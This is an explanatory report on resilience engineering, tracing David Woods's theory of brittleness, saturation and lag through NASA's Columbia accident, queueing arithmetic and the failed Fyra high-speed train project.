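# Brittleness, Lag and Saturation: Resilience Engineering's Account of Complex Systems and the Deployment of AI

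## The NASA failures behind resilience engineering, and its basic terms

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how organisations of people and machines cope with events nobody planned for, and how they build or lose the ability to do so. Its researchers have worked in hospitals, cockpits, power stations, fire services and, more recently, software companies. David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, is its main theorist on why growing systems become easier to break. He has studied safety in aviation, nuclear power and critical care medicine for some forty years.

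The field grew out of failures at NASA. In the 1990s NASA worked to the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", which meant more missions in less time for less money. Three of its exploration missions failed in 1999, the year it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander. On February 1, 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and the seven people aboard. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods treats these losses as one history of an organisation growing more brittle under pressure for efficiency. He dates the start of the field's work to 2000, before the loss of Columbia. In No Way Out's *Outmaneuver Complexity*, a podcast interview from March 2025, he sums up the field's subject as the question "how do you prepare to be surprised?"

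### How NASA came to accept the foam

Columbia broke up sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the External Tank, the shuttle's large fuel tank, 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam broke the heat shield on the front edge of the left wing. On the way down, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

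NASA had known for more than twenty years that the tank shed foam. Its specification required a tank that shed no dangerous debris, and engineers built the heat shield on that assumption, with parts so soft that a thumbnail left a mark. Yet technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had photographs. Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam shaped by hand around a fitting that joined the tank to the shuttle.

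Under NASA's rules, when the shuttle programme's control board labelled an event an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named part of the agency had to solve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. The board applied the label to the first known loss of bipod foam, in June 1983. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the damaged tiles. Their paperwork did not mention correcting the cause of the damage, the shedding of foam.

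Over the next decade, NASA came to describe foam damage in milder terms. Around 1990 it began to call the damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job that takes up time between flights. In 1992, after another loss of bipod foam, one office classified the damage as an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project declared that the foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". The two offices were contradicting each other, because accepting a risk means acknowledging a threat. The Board concluded that managers had come to confuse an accepted risk with something that was not a safety issue.

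Debris had already damaged a shuttle in December 1988, when a piece of a booster rocket's nose cap hit Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 dents and found one tile missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the gap, and the mission's commander told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

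The decision closest to the Columbia accident came in the autumn of 2002. During the launch of STS-112 on October 7, a chunk of bipod foam about a foot long came off and gouged the insulation on a booster rocket's attachment ring. NASA's photo analysts recommended labeling the loss an In-Flight Anomaly. The control board refused, although it had used that label for every earlier bipod foam loss it knew of. Instead, it gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and report by December 5. NASA planned to launch STS-113 on November 10, before the report was due. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's last flight, STS-107, which flew after STS-113 despite its lower number.

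At the readiness review for STS-113, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, three of them with known bipod losses. He also said, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance that no foam would come off the same area at 99 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board showed that this estimate was based on 61 flights chosen to leave out three earlier losses, and that it treated the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, as equal to the left. The Board counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA found two of the seven only after the accident, when the Board made it go back through its images.

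The appeal to 112 safe flights was also weak because only flights with a bipod loss bear on how dangerous a bipod loss is, and the managers counted three. If one such loss in five would destroy the shuttle, the chance of getting through three unharmed is still 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Three safe landings were therefore too few to show whether the defect was harmless or that dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman had objected to the same inference after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had taken earlier flights with eroded rubber seals as proof that erosion was safe. The seals were not designed to erode at all, so Feynman saw the erosion as a clue that something was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls NASA's habit of accepting such defects as safe the "normalization of deviance".

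Managers were under pressure to meet a launch date when they broke with their own practice in October 2002. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on launching a station section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. By late summer 2002, delays meant that NASA had to fly ten flights in under sixteen months to meet that date. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past their 180-day limit and made NASA miss the Node 2 date.

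In earlier years, if one shuttle flight was delayed, NASA could fly another in its place. But station parts had to go up in a fixed order and fit around Russian launches, so a delay to one mission now pushed back the missions after it. Staff told the Board that this was a new kind of pressure.

Schedule pressure explains only part of why NASA came to accept foam loss. Senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure, but the workforce reported plenty of it, and the Board sided with the workforce. On the STS-112 decision itself, however, the Board wrote only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the managers. Foam had also become a turnaround issue a decade before anyone set the Node 2 date, so the schedule better explains the last step, when reopening the question would have meant missing a launch date. The slogan of the 1990s is also only a partial explanation, since the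 reasoning that Feynman attacked dates from the 1980s. The Board traced the organisational causes back to the compromises NASA made to win approval for the shuttle in the first place.

Analysts noticed the foam strike on the second day of Columbia's flight. Managers decided not to have the crew inspect the wing and not to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit. NASA had a Debris Assessment Team at work, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged to be well led and to have the right expertise. But the team's charter was vague, and it had little direct contact with the managers making the decisions.

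Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls Columbia a vivid example of people discounting evidence under production pressure. Ohio State University's *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons Of Columbia Accident Report, Expert Says* (2003) reported his earlier concern that hindsight bias would lead people to misread the Board's conclusions. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see earlier warnings as clearer than they were once the outcome is known. Foam had come off on most earlier flights without killing a crew, so the strongest evidence of discounting is what people at NASA had in writing before the launch. The specification had forbidden debris from the beginning. In 1999 an independent assessment team had told NASA that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. The photo analysts had made their recommendation three months before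 Columbia flew.

### The 2006 volume and the basic terms

Woods advised the investigation, and in October 2003 he testified at *The Future of NASA* (2003), a hearing of the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the agency's direction. A year later, a small group of safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for what *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* (Patriarca, 2021) describes as the field's first symposium. Three of the field's leading figures, Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson, then edited its founding volume, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006).

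The volume proposed that safety work should aim for resilience, which resilience engineers define, in Patriarca's summary, as a system's ability to adjust how it functions before or after changes and disturbances, so that it keeps working through continuous stress or a major mishap. Conventional safety management identifies how an accident happened or might happen, and adds barriers such as procedures, alarms and training courses. Resilience engineers hold that this works for hazards somebody has already thought of. They also hold that success and failure both come from the everyday improvising people do to get work done under conditions that never quite match the plan. In his chapter, Woods argued that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. Staff at many levels see trouble coming and fill the gaps. Because they do it well, managers elsewhere can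 miss that any gap exists, and may cut the slack that the staff have been using.

A restaurant kitchen on a busy evening illustrates the field's terms. The cooks, the waiters, the ovens, the ticket printer and the company that runs the restaurant form a *socio-technical system*, a set of people, organisations and machines that produce a result together. Getting four dishes to one table at the same time is *joint activity*, work in which people and machines depend on one another's actions and must coordinate over time. If the owner buys a second freezer in case the first one fails, the kitchen gains *robustness*, the ability to withstand disturbances that someone foresaw and designed for.

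Now a coach party of forty walks in without a booking. The pastry cook already knows how to run the grill, which is part of the kitchen's *adaptive capacity*, the ability it has in advance to change how it works when events differ from expectations. Two of the six burners are still free, and they are part of the kitchen's *capacity for manoeuvre*, the portion of its adaptive capacity that is unused and available for the next demand. When every burner is lit and every cook is busy, the kitchen has reached *saturation*, the state in which current demands have used up the capacity for manoeuvre. The manager phones an off-duty cook, who arrives forty minutes later. Those forty minutes are *lag*, the delay between a change in the world and an effective response to it.

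*Brittleness* is a system's tendency to fail suddenly when events push it past its limits. A brittle kitchen might serve eighty guests well but send cold food to everyone when there are ninety. Woods calls the opposite *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch beyond normal limits when surprised. A kitchen with this ability might cut the menu to three dishes, borrow an oven next door and feed everyone, though slowly.

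A *complexity penalty* is a new difficulty, such as a hidden dependency, that comes with growth in capability or scale. If the restaurant joins an online ordering service, it sells more meals but stops receiving orders whenever a computer server in another city goes down. *Decompensation* happens when a system compensates for a growing problem until its responses are exhausted, then collapses. For example, a chef packs a failing refrigerator with ice every morning, until one hot day the ice runs out and the whole stock spoils. Units are *working at cross-purposes* when each one's sensible local action makes the whole worse off, as when waiters seat guests fast to shorten the queue at the door and swamp the cooks. Woods's theory names three patterns of breakdown: decompensation, working at cross-purposes, and getting stuck in outdated approaches. He places Columbia in the third.

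### Four meanings of resilience and four abilities

People in different fields use the word "resilience" to mean different things. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) separates four uses, and the shuttle programme offers an example of each. The first is rebound, the return to normal after a shock, as when NASA flew again after Challenger. The second is robustness, the ability to withstand disturbances that designers have modelled well. Engineers were aiming for this when they poked vent holes in the tank's foam to let out trapped gas. The third is graceful extensibility, the ability to find new ways to respond to a surprise. Managers could have shown it during Columbia's last flight if they had treated the foam strike as a surprise and looked for new ways to inspect, repair or rescue the shuttle. The fourth is sustained adaptability, the ability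 to keep adapting through repeated cycles of change. The shuttle programme needed it as budgets shrank, contractors took over work and the space station made flights depend on one another.

The distinctions matter because an organisation can do well on one meaning and badly on another. NASA rebounded from Challenger, but seventeen years later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same communication problems. Woods also distinguishes all four from reliability, which he describes in Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021) as a record of past performance. Anyone who relies on that record assumes that the future will resemble the past. The 112 flights were such a record. Woods's own example is Houston, where Hurricane Harvey brought the third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years.

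Woods used NASA as an example when he explained to Increment how to prepare for surprise. Mission Control rehearsed anomalies constantly in the Apollo years. By his account, the exercises were meant to practise teamwork in the face of something unexpected, whatever the particular fault. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board still highly praised the way Mission Control solved problems that the flight rules did not cover. This complicates the view of NASA as brittle. The agency had a good deal of adaptive capacity in January 2003 but left much of it idle, because the managers who could have called on it had already classed foam as a repair matter.

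Hollnagel instead describes resilience through four abilities, which Patriarca glosses as knowing what to do (responding), what to look for (monitoring), what to expect (anticipating) and what has happened (learning). The Columbia accident involved a failure of each. Managers did not respond to the strike with an inspection. In monitoring, NASA did not improve its records of tile damage, although the investigators of the 1988 damage had noted that better records would make trends easier to follow. NASA failed to anticipate when it did not update the official hazard analysis for debris after STS-112. Managers also failed to learn from the 1988 scare, which played no part in how they handled a similar strike fourteen years later.

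Hollnagel also developed a tool for assessing these abilities, the Resilience Analysis Grid. An analyst first defines the system and its boundaries, then adapts a standard set of questions to it with the help of people who know the work. Staff rate their organisation on each question, and the analyst plots the ratings for each ability on a star-shaped chart. Researchers have used the grid to study railways, air traffic and hospitals. Its weakness is that it relies on staff to rate their own organisation. NASA's first briefings to the Board described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and the Board found that this did not reflect reality. The same managers would presumably have given NASA high ratings on the grid.

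### Giving up output, and keeping experts in reserve

Resilience engineers draw two remedies from the case. One is the *sacrifice judgment*, a decision to give up output now for safety later. In October 2002 it would have meant holding STS-113 on the ground until the tank project had explained the foam. A smaller sacrifice was possible in January 2003, when NASA could have used some of the crew's time and the controllers' attention to inspect the wing. The Board worked out a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home, so an inspection could have been worthwhile.

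Such judgments are hard because the loss is certain and falls on a particular manager right away. If the sacrifice works, nothing happens, and nobody can show that an accident would have happened otherwise. Shuttles also came back with debris damage after every flight, so NASA could not have kept flying if it had stopped each time. The Board itself acknowledged that aggressive schedules are often the sign of a healthy institution. Being willing to make sacrifices is therefore of little use without some way of deciding when to make them.

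NASA had a rule that forced such a sacrifice. Once a problem was labeled an In-Flight Anomaly, no shuttle could launch until it was explained. The rule had been weakening since 1992, when a shuttle first flew with a foam anomaly still open, and in October 2002 the control board avoided it by calling the problem an "action". On this reading, the useful reform is to make the pause automatic and give the power to waive it to people who aren't responsible for the schedule. A task force had suggested something similar in 2002, with three "keys" to every launch held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body.

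The other remedy is a standing reserve of experts, which NASA set up as the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the accident includes the Center's implementation plan, from the Langley Research Center and dated August 2003, the same month as the Board's report. The Center is meant to let engineers who belong to no flight programme take a second look at a problem that a programme's own staff think they have understood. In resilience engineering's terms, this is capacity for manoeuvre that the agency holds back from daily production. Columbia's Debris Assessment Team shows both why such a reserve is needed and what limits it. Its members were skilled and working on the right question, but they lacked standing, a clear charter and a line to the managers in charge. A reserve without those would have fared no better.

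NASA's history suggests that such a body may not stay independent. After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their money came from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. The commission on the Challenger accident asked for an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA opened a headquarters office in 1986 without giving it that authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes for funding. The government's auditors objected in 1990 and suggested central funding, which NASA had still not introduced in 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A reserve funded by the programmes can lose its independence in the same way, however good its engineers are.

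## How growth produces brittleness, lag and saturation

Woods's theory applies both to organisations short of money and time, as NASA was in the years before the Columbia accident, and to organisations that are doing well. He argues that people exploit each improvement until the system is again running close to its limits, and that they know less about the new limits than they did about the old ones.

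### From a new capability to a new kind of failure

The cycle begins with a system that works. Suppose a retail company builds a computing service so that its finance team can run large reports overnight. Other teams notice that the reports arrive on time and begin using the service to run jobs its builders never considered, because nothing in the design stops them.

As use of the service grows, more of the company depends on it. The sales team starts setting shop prices each morning from the overnight figures. The prices are better, but the added dependence brings a complexity penalty. A delay at 3 a.m. now causes trouble in every shop at nine. Few people in sales know how the service works, and its builders may not know that sales uses it.

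The service loses slack as it grows. At first, half of the machines stood idle at night. A manager looking at costs sees idle machines as waste, so the company fills them with more jobs. Each step earns money but also makes the service more brittle, without anyone choosing that outcome.

Then one night a team submits an unusually large job. It ties up the machines, so the jobs behind it wait and the price lists never arrive. The builders had protected the service against broken disks and power cuts, but not against a customer who did not exist when they designed it. After the outage, the builders limit job size. The other teams then trust the service more than before, and the cycle starts again on a larger scale.

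In *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise*, a set of slides from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Alderson (2019) distinguishes two kinds of surprise. A situational surprise, such as a broken disk, fits what people already believe about how things work, while a fundamental surprise refutes those beliefs. More data helps with situational surprises because the people in charge know what to watch for. Nobody can list the signs of a fundamental surprise in advance, and early news of one would surprise people sooner rather than prevent the surprise.

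Woods saw one such cycle up close during the artificial intelligence boom of the 1980s, when he worked in Pittsburgh. In a podcast interview with John Willis, he recalled that people expected AI programs to improve performance dramatically and automatically wherever companies installed them. He said that only one of the start-ups from universities such as Stanford and MIT was still active a few years later, and it had turned to selling advanced software engineering. He was speaking from memory, not from a count of firms. He argued that the technology did change a great deal, but in places its promoters had not expected. If people misjudge where a new capability will be useful, they will probably also misjudge where it will cause trouble.

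### The laws of stretched systems and fluency

Woods and his colleagues describe this cycle with what they call two general laws. According to the *law of stretched systems*, people stretch every system to work at its capacity, and they use any improvement at once to work harder and faster. Woods told Willis that reviews of new technology kept finding that designers had promised a lighter workload, but the organisations' leaders had used the technology to ask staff for more work, done faster and in more complicated ways.

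Road planners see a similar effect, called induced demand, when a wider road attracts enough new traffic to fill it. But the word "every" overstates the law. People keep fire extinguishers in reserve for emergencies, and a regulator can require a power station to have a spare generator. The law holds best where one group gains from using up slack and the harm from losing it falls on another group, or on the same group much later. It describes a pressure that rules and habits can resist for a time.

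The *law of fluency* explains why the loss of slack is so hard to see. As Woods argued in his 2006 chapter, staff who fill gaps well also hide them. For example, a night operator at the retail company might restart a stuck job every Tuesday at 3 a.m. The morning report would then show that all jobs finished. A manager who reads only the report would think the service runs itself, and might decide that it no longer needs a night operator.

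Automatic controls hide trouble in the same way, as Woods pointed out to Willis. As a house's insulation slowly rots, a thermostat keeps the temperature at 20 degrees by running the heater a little longer each week. The owner feels no change until a very cold night, when the temperature starts to fall even though the heater is running continuously.

The two laws reinforce each other, because people use up slack and skilled work hides its loss. Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, part of an online course with Woods, adds that adaptations that keep a system going can contribute to brittle performance later if nobody manages them. In the retail company, the Tuesday restart also removes any reason to find out why the job sticks.

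The law of fluency is difficult to use as evidence because a healthy system and a fragile system with skilled staff can both produce a smooth record, and an outsider cannot tell them apart from the record alone. The effort behind the record is more informative. If manual restarts, overtime hours or calls to off-duty staff increase while output stays level, the system needs more effort to produce the same output.

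### Robust yet fragile

Protecting a system against each new failure as it appears may not break the cycle. In 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle found that systems which designers or evolution have tuned to withstand particular disturbances tend to be fragile to other disturbances and to mistakes in their own design. Researchers call such systems "robust yet fragile".

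A forest like those Carlson and Doyle modeled illustrates the mechanism. Foresters who know where lightning usually strikes can cut many firebreaks there and plant the rest of the land densely. They lose little timber to ordinary fires and little land to firebreaks. But if a spark lands in the dense part, nothing stops the fire. A forest with randomly scattered gaps would have held less timber, but a spark in an unexpected place would have done less damage.

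Alderson defines a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances, and fragile if it does not. Calling a network robust therefore means little without specifying the property (say, the amount of traffic it carries), the parts that count as the network, the acceptable change (1 percent or 5 percent), and the disturbances. The same network can be robust to broken cables but fragile to a flood of requests.

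Alderson also argues that much of the complexity in engineered systems exists to make them robust, and has little to do with their basic function. A car without mirrors, airbags, traction control or a temperature gauge will still drive. His slides include a 2014 count of 4,746 genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, of which 302 are listed as essential and 4,439 as non-essential. The bacterium can survive without a "non-essential" gene, but a gene that does nothing in a warm dish of nutrients may matter a great deal in a gut. Alderson takes this to mean that most of the parts are there to help the bacterium cope with bad conditions.

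Each protective layer can fail or be used for a purpose its designers did not intend. Alderson's examples include the internet's basic protocol, which forwards every packet of data as best it can. This makes it good at getting messages through, but it also lets an attacker overwhelm a website with packets. Similarly, the immune system protects the body but can also inflame it. People then add another layer to guard against the new weakness, and Alderson calls the result a spiral of complexity and robustness.

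People who have worked together on the trade-off disagree about how firmly it is established. Woods told Willis that "robust yet fragile" is a proven theorem and that brittleness is therefore universal. Alderson, who names Woods and Doyle among his long-standing collaborators, presents the claim that nobody can overcome the trade-off as a conjecture.

There is a proven result for a narrower class of systems, and Alderson lists it among his examples of hard limits. It concerns feedback loops, such as the one that holds an aircraft level by measuring its tilt and correcting it. Let S(ω) stand for how strongly the loop passes on a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω. A value below 1 means that the loop dampens the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it makes the disturbance worse. For a broad class of linear loops that are stable before anyone adds the feedback, Bode's integral states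 that

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the loop dampens disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Fragility really is conserved here, so an engineer who makes the aircraft steadier against slow gusts has to accept a worse response to disturbances at some other frequency.

No comparable equation exists for a hospital or a company. People in an organisation can change the rules of the loop while it runs, add resources, or give up a goal, and the theorem does not cover these changes. A new safeguard may also add more robustness than it removes elsewhere. Many examples support the weaker claim that each improvement may create weaknesses nobody has looked for, and that claim is enough for most of Woods's argument. It does not imply that a growing system becomes more dangerous overall. Alderson says that modern cars and planes are more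 robust than their predecessors, and that their new fragilities are hard to understand.

### The theory of graceful extensibility

In 2018, Woods published the theory of graceful extensibility to explain how some systems survive surprises when their designers cannot remove every weakness in advance. *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about complex software systems, describes the theory's target as sustained adaptability, which is missing in systems that adapt well at first but collapse when some feature of their environment changes. One of Woods's requirements for any such theory is that it give a unit of any size a way to adjust how it adapts.

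The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) acknowledges that these assumptions sound banal, since nobody believes the opposite, but argues that designers often act as if they were false. The retail company's builders, for example, knew that use of the system would change but still designed it for the finance team's reports.

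Woods derives ten statements, which he calls "proto-theorems", from the two assumptions. They apply to any *unit*, which can be a person, a team, a company or a network of companies. The wording below simplifies the version that *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) used to test the theory on a Dutch railway project.

Managing the risk of saturation:

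1. Every unit's adaptive capacity is finite, so every unit has limits.
2. Events will keep falling outside those limits, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle.
3. Units therefore need some way to extend their capacity when demand threatens to exhaust it.

Networks of units:

4. No unit has enough range to manage the risk alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighbouring units can watch one another, and can extend or restrict one another's capacity.
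6. Units that pursue their own goals change the pressures on other units, which respond by looking for a better balance among their own trade-offs.

Outmanoeuvring constraints:

7. Units perform differently near saturation than far from it, so they need two kinds of adaptive capacity, "base" and "extended", and each limits the other.
8. Every unit is local, and no position in the network is best or all-seeing.
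9. Any viewpoint reveals some things and hides others, but units can overcome this by shifting between viewpoints and comparing them.
10. A unit's picture of its own and others' capacity never fully matches the truth, so miscalibration is normal and correcting it takes continuous effort.

The railway project shows how the statements fit together. The Dutch and Belgian railways wanted a high-speed train, the Fyra V250, to run between Amsterdam and Brussels. They had little experience of building such trains, so they signed a contract under which the supplier would design, build and deliver them ready to run, and carry the risk. The contract gave the railways little chance to monitor or influence the design and testing, so they could not foresee maintenance problems. The trains arrived five years late. When service began on December 9, 2012, the railways cancelled the older train on the route.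 On January 17, 2013, after a series of faults and after ice tore a base plate from one train, they withdrew the whole fleet.

Each railway had limits (1) and met faults beyond them (2). They tried to stretch those limits with a helpdesk for drivers, extra platform staff and more room on the tracks (3). Cross-border faults required operators and track managers from two countries to work together (4), and the supplier did not tell the others about every defect it knew of (5). The Dutch government pressed the national railway for high returns as its sole shareholder, and also demanded punctual trains as the authority that awarded the route (6).

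The theory distinguishes between base and extended capacity (7). Base capacity handles the normal range of work, and an organisation improves it by getting the same result from fewer resources. When work nears the limit, the organisation relies on extended capacity, which it improves by getting more out of the resources it has. An organisation can spend money on only one of them at a time. The Belgian railway concentrated on cutting costs and unprofitable activities even when its performance was close to saturation.

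The last three statements are about knowledge. The supplier wanted to deliver trains and the railways wanted help with faults, so they saw the remaining work differently (8, 9). A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the passengers' point of view was no longer considered at all. At each stage people overestimated what they could handle (10), so the service started in winter with faults still unresolved.

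Woods defines the *risk of saturation* by comparing a unit's remaining capacity for manoeuvre with what it will need to meet current and coming demands. He proposes that managers control this risk whatever else they are trying to achieve, because some change will eventually upset even the best plan and the unit will need capacity left to respond. The risk depends on coming demands as well as current workload, so a fire crew working at full capacity on the last call of the night faces less risk than a half-idle crew with a gale on the way.

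### Two worked examples

Woods gives no formula for the risk of saturation. Two examples with round numbers, invented for this report, show how the risk changes.

The first is about saturation. A clerk deals with jobs one at a time, in order of arrival. The jobs arrive at random, and each takes a random length of time that averages six minutes, so the clerk can finish ten an hour. Mathematicians call this an M/M/1 queue. If μ is the number of jobs the clerk can finish in an hour and λ is the number that arrive, the mean time between a job's arrival and its completion is

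W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the clerk is busy | Mean number of jobs present | Mean time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 60 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 120 minutes |

Going from 5 arrivals an hour to 5.5 adds a little over a minute to the mean time, while going from 9 to 9.5 adds an hour. A manager who looks only at how busy the clerk is would see the second increase as a modest improvement in efficiency, from 90 to 95 percent. At 10 arrivals an hour, demand equals the clerk's capacity, and the queue has no stable length and tends to grow without limit.

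Recovery also slows down, which is one way saturation produces lag. Suppose a bad morning leaves 20 extra jobs on the desk. The backlog shrinks at the clerk's working rate minus the arrival rate, so clearing it takes 4 hours on average when 5 jobs arrive an hour and 40 hours when 9.5 do. A second bad morning may well come during those 40 hours.

Jobs wait in this example because their timing varies randomly and the clerk has little spare capacity. If jobs arrived exactly on schedule and each took exactly six minutes, nobody would wait even at 9.5 an hour, which is why a plan based on averages looks safe. A human clerk would also adapt in ways the formula leaves out, perhaps by dealing with the urgent jobs first, skipping the paperwork or calling a colleague. These are forms of graceful extensibility, so the formula describes what happens to a unit that has none.

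The second example is about lag. A team receives 100 jobs on the first day, and the number rises by 10 every day. It can handle 130 a day, so it reaches its limit three days later. Help takes five days to arrive after someone asks for it. For the help to be there when the load reaches 130, the team has to ask five days earlier, and at a growth of 10 a day the load was then

130 − (5 × 10) = 80.

The load is already 100 on the first day, so if it had been growing before then, the right time to ask for help was two days earlier, when the load was 80. The team could then have handled 50 more jobs a day, so a request for help would have looked absurd to anyone who did not know about the growth and the delay.

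If the team waits until it reaches its limit of 130 jobs a day, help arrives when the load is 180. By then the team has fallen 10, 20, 30 and 40 jobs short on successive days, leaving a backlog of 100. The helpers must cover the 50 jobs a day above the team's limit, keep up with further growth, and clear the backlog.

In the interview with Willis, Woods called lag "saturation in time" and pointed out that newcomers need someone to explain the situation and fit them into the work, which only the people who are already overloaded can do. Suppose that preparing for the helpers reduces the team's capacity by 10 jobs a day until they arrive. Its working capacity falls to 120, and it has to ask for help at a load of 70.

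The example also quantifies the risk of saturation. At a load of 80, the team's capacity for manoeuvre is 50, and the load will grow by 50 before help can come. The margin is zero, although the team is only 62 percent busy. Faster growth lowers the load at which the team must ask for help, to 30 if the load grows by 20 a day. If demand can grow by more than 26 jobs a day, even a team with no work would be asking too late, and only help that is already standing by can arrive in time. Hospital wards and fire crews deal with this problem daily.

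The arithmetic does not include the drawbacks of requesting help early. Growth often stops by itself. If the load had levelled off at 110, the team would have paid for helpers it did not need, and after a few such episodes its managers would be slower to approve requests.

### Three patterns of breakdown, and the Messy 9

The theory's three patterns of breakdown are three ways a system can become saturated. Each pattern corresponds to one of the proto-theorems, and Woods names a skill that offsets it.

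Anticipation, such as asking for help at a load of 80, counters decompensation (3). Moerman and colleagues found decompensation in the last weeks of the Fyra train service, when disruption spread faster than the railways could find, agree on and carry out solutions. The railways ran trains less often and kept more in reserve, but this wasn't enough, and without the older service they had nothing to fall back on.

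The remedy for working at cross-purposes (5) is synchronisation across roles and levels. The Fyra's supplier chose design principles that suited building the trains but caused difficulty for the people who had to maintain and run them. This could happen without anyone being careless, because the contract gave the supplier only the job of building the trains and left others to deal with the consequences.

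An organisation gets stuck in outdated approaches when it stops checking its view of its own abilities against new evidence (10). Woods recommends proactive learning, which means revising that view before a failure forces the organisation to. In the Fyra project, staff covered design faults with poorly managed workarounds, and the faults kept returning. As the pressure rose and managers most needed alternatives, they put less effort into looking for them.

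The patterns overlap in practice. The railways ran out of responses partly because they were at odds with the supplier, and they had no fallback partly because they held on to an old plan. Any single label for the Fyra would leave out part of what went wrong. The skills are easier to tell apart than the failures, and an organisation can train people in them separately.

Woods also has a looser vocabulary for trouble in complex systems, the "Messy 9". Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* lists them as congestion, cascades, conflicts, saturation, lag, friction, tempos, surprises and tangles. Most of these words have their ordinary meanings. Congestion is a build-up at a point that many people share, and a cascade is one failure setting off others. Friction makes each action take more effort than it should. Tempos are the different speeds at which events and responses move, and tangles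 are dependencies too complicated for anyone to trace in full.

The list is a set of things to look for, in no causal order. Its entries are not independent. In the clerk's queue, for example, congestion and lag both come from operating close to saturation. A person reviewing an incident might use the nine words as prompts to keep looking after finding the first cause, but an incident that matches six of them is not necessarily worse than one that matches three.

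### Do the ten statements follow from the two assumptions?

Woods calls his ten statements proto-theorems, and some of them do follow, or nearly follow, from their premises, as a theorem must. If resources are finite and adapting uses them, every unit's adaptive capacity has a limit (1). If base and extended capacity draw on the same budget, spending on one leaves less for the other, which is the trade-off in (7). Observation also takes time and money, so no unit can see everything, which is the more defensible half of (8). If the world keeps changing and a unit has limited means to study it, some of what the unit believes about itself will be out of date (10).

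The largest gap in the derivation is at the second statement, that events will keep falling outside a unit's limits. Endless change does not guarantee this, since a high enough sea wall can hold back every tide even though the tides never stop. Woods's conclusion follows only if change keeps bringing new kinds of event, or if people will use up whatever margin they have. Under the law of stretched systems, people do use up their margin, and a system running at its limit will eventually meet an event beyond it. But that law is based on observing organisations, so much of the theory rests on a human habit that a rule or an unusual manager might break.

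Several later statements are generalisations of the same sort. Whether neighbours can see one another's difficulties and affect them (5) depends on the network's design. Statement 6, that units respond to pressure by searching for a better balance, is a claim about behaviour. Comparing viewpoints often does overcome the limits of each one (9), but sometimes a committee of people with different viewpoints produces only delay. The assumptions also do not imply that a unit's errors will run in a particular direction. Woods holds that units tend to underestimate demand and overestimate their own capacity, which fits the Fyra, but a unit could in principle err towards caution.

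The argument for coordination (4) is weaker than it appears. If every unit is limited and some events exceed those limits, then no unit can cope with everything alone. But the whole network is also a unit by Woods's definition, so it is limited too. Coordination extends the limits but doesn't remove them. A single unit also has other options, such as keeping a bigger reserve or dropping a goal.

There are also objections to (7) and (8). The clerk's queue behaves very differently at 5 arrivals an hour and at 9.5, but one smooth formula describes both, so a difference in performance does not by itself show that there are two kinds of capacity. And a position can be the best in a network without giving a view of everything. The evaluators of the Fyra strongly favoured a central "system integrator" to take charge of the whole, which suggests that they thought some positions were better than others.

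The remaining statements are close to definitions. A unit that cannot respond beyond its limits is brittle by definition (2). Any unit that is to survive needs a way to extend its capacity when its base capacity runs out (3), and graceful extensibility is the name for whatever does the extending. The statement that every viewpoint hides something (the first half of 9) does little more than describe what a viewpoint is. These statements cannot be evidence for the theory, but they are useful because they draw attention to the edge of a system's range, which most performance measures don't cover.

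Moerman and colleagues describe their railway study as a first attempt to test the theory. They collected reports, videos and internal memos about the Fyra, marked 430 passages, and narrowed these to 176. They then broke Woods's ten statements into 24 smaller patterns, checked whether the case showed each one, and counted 21 matches.

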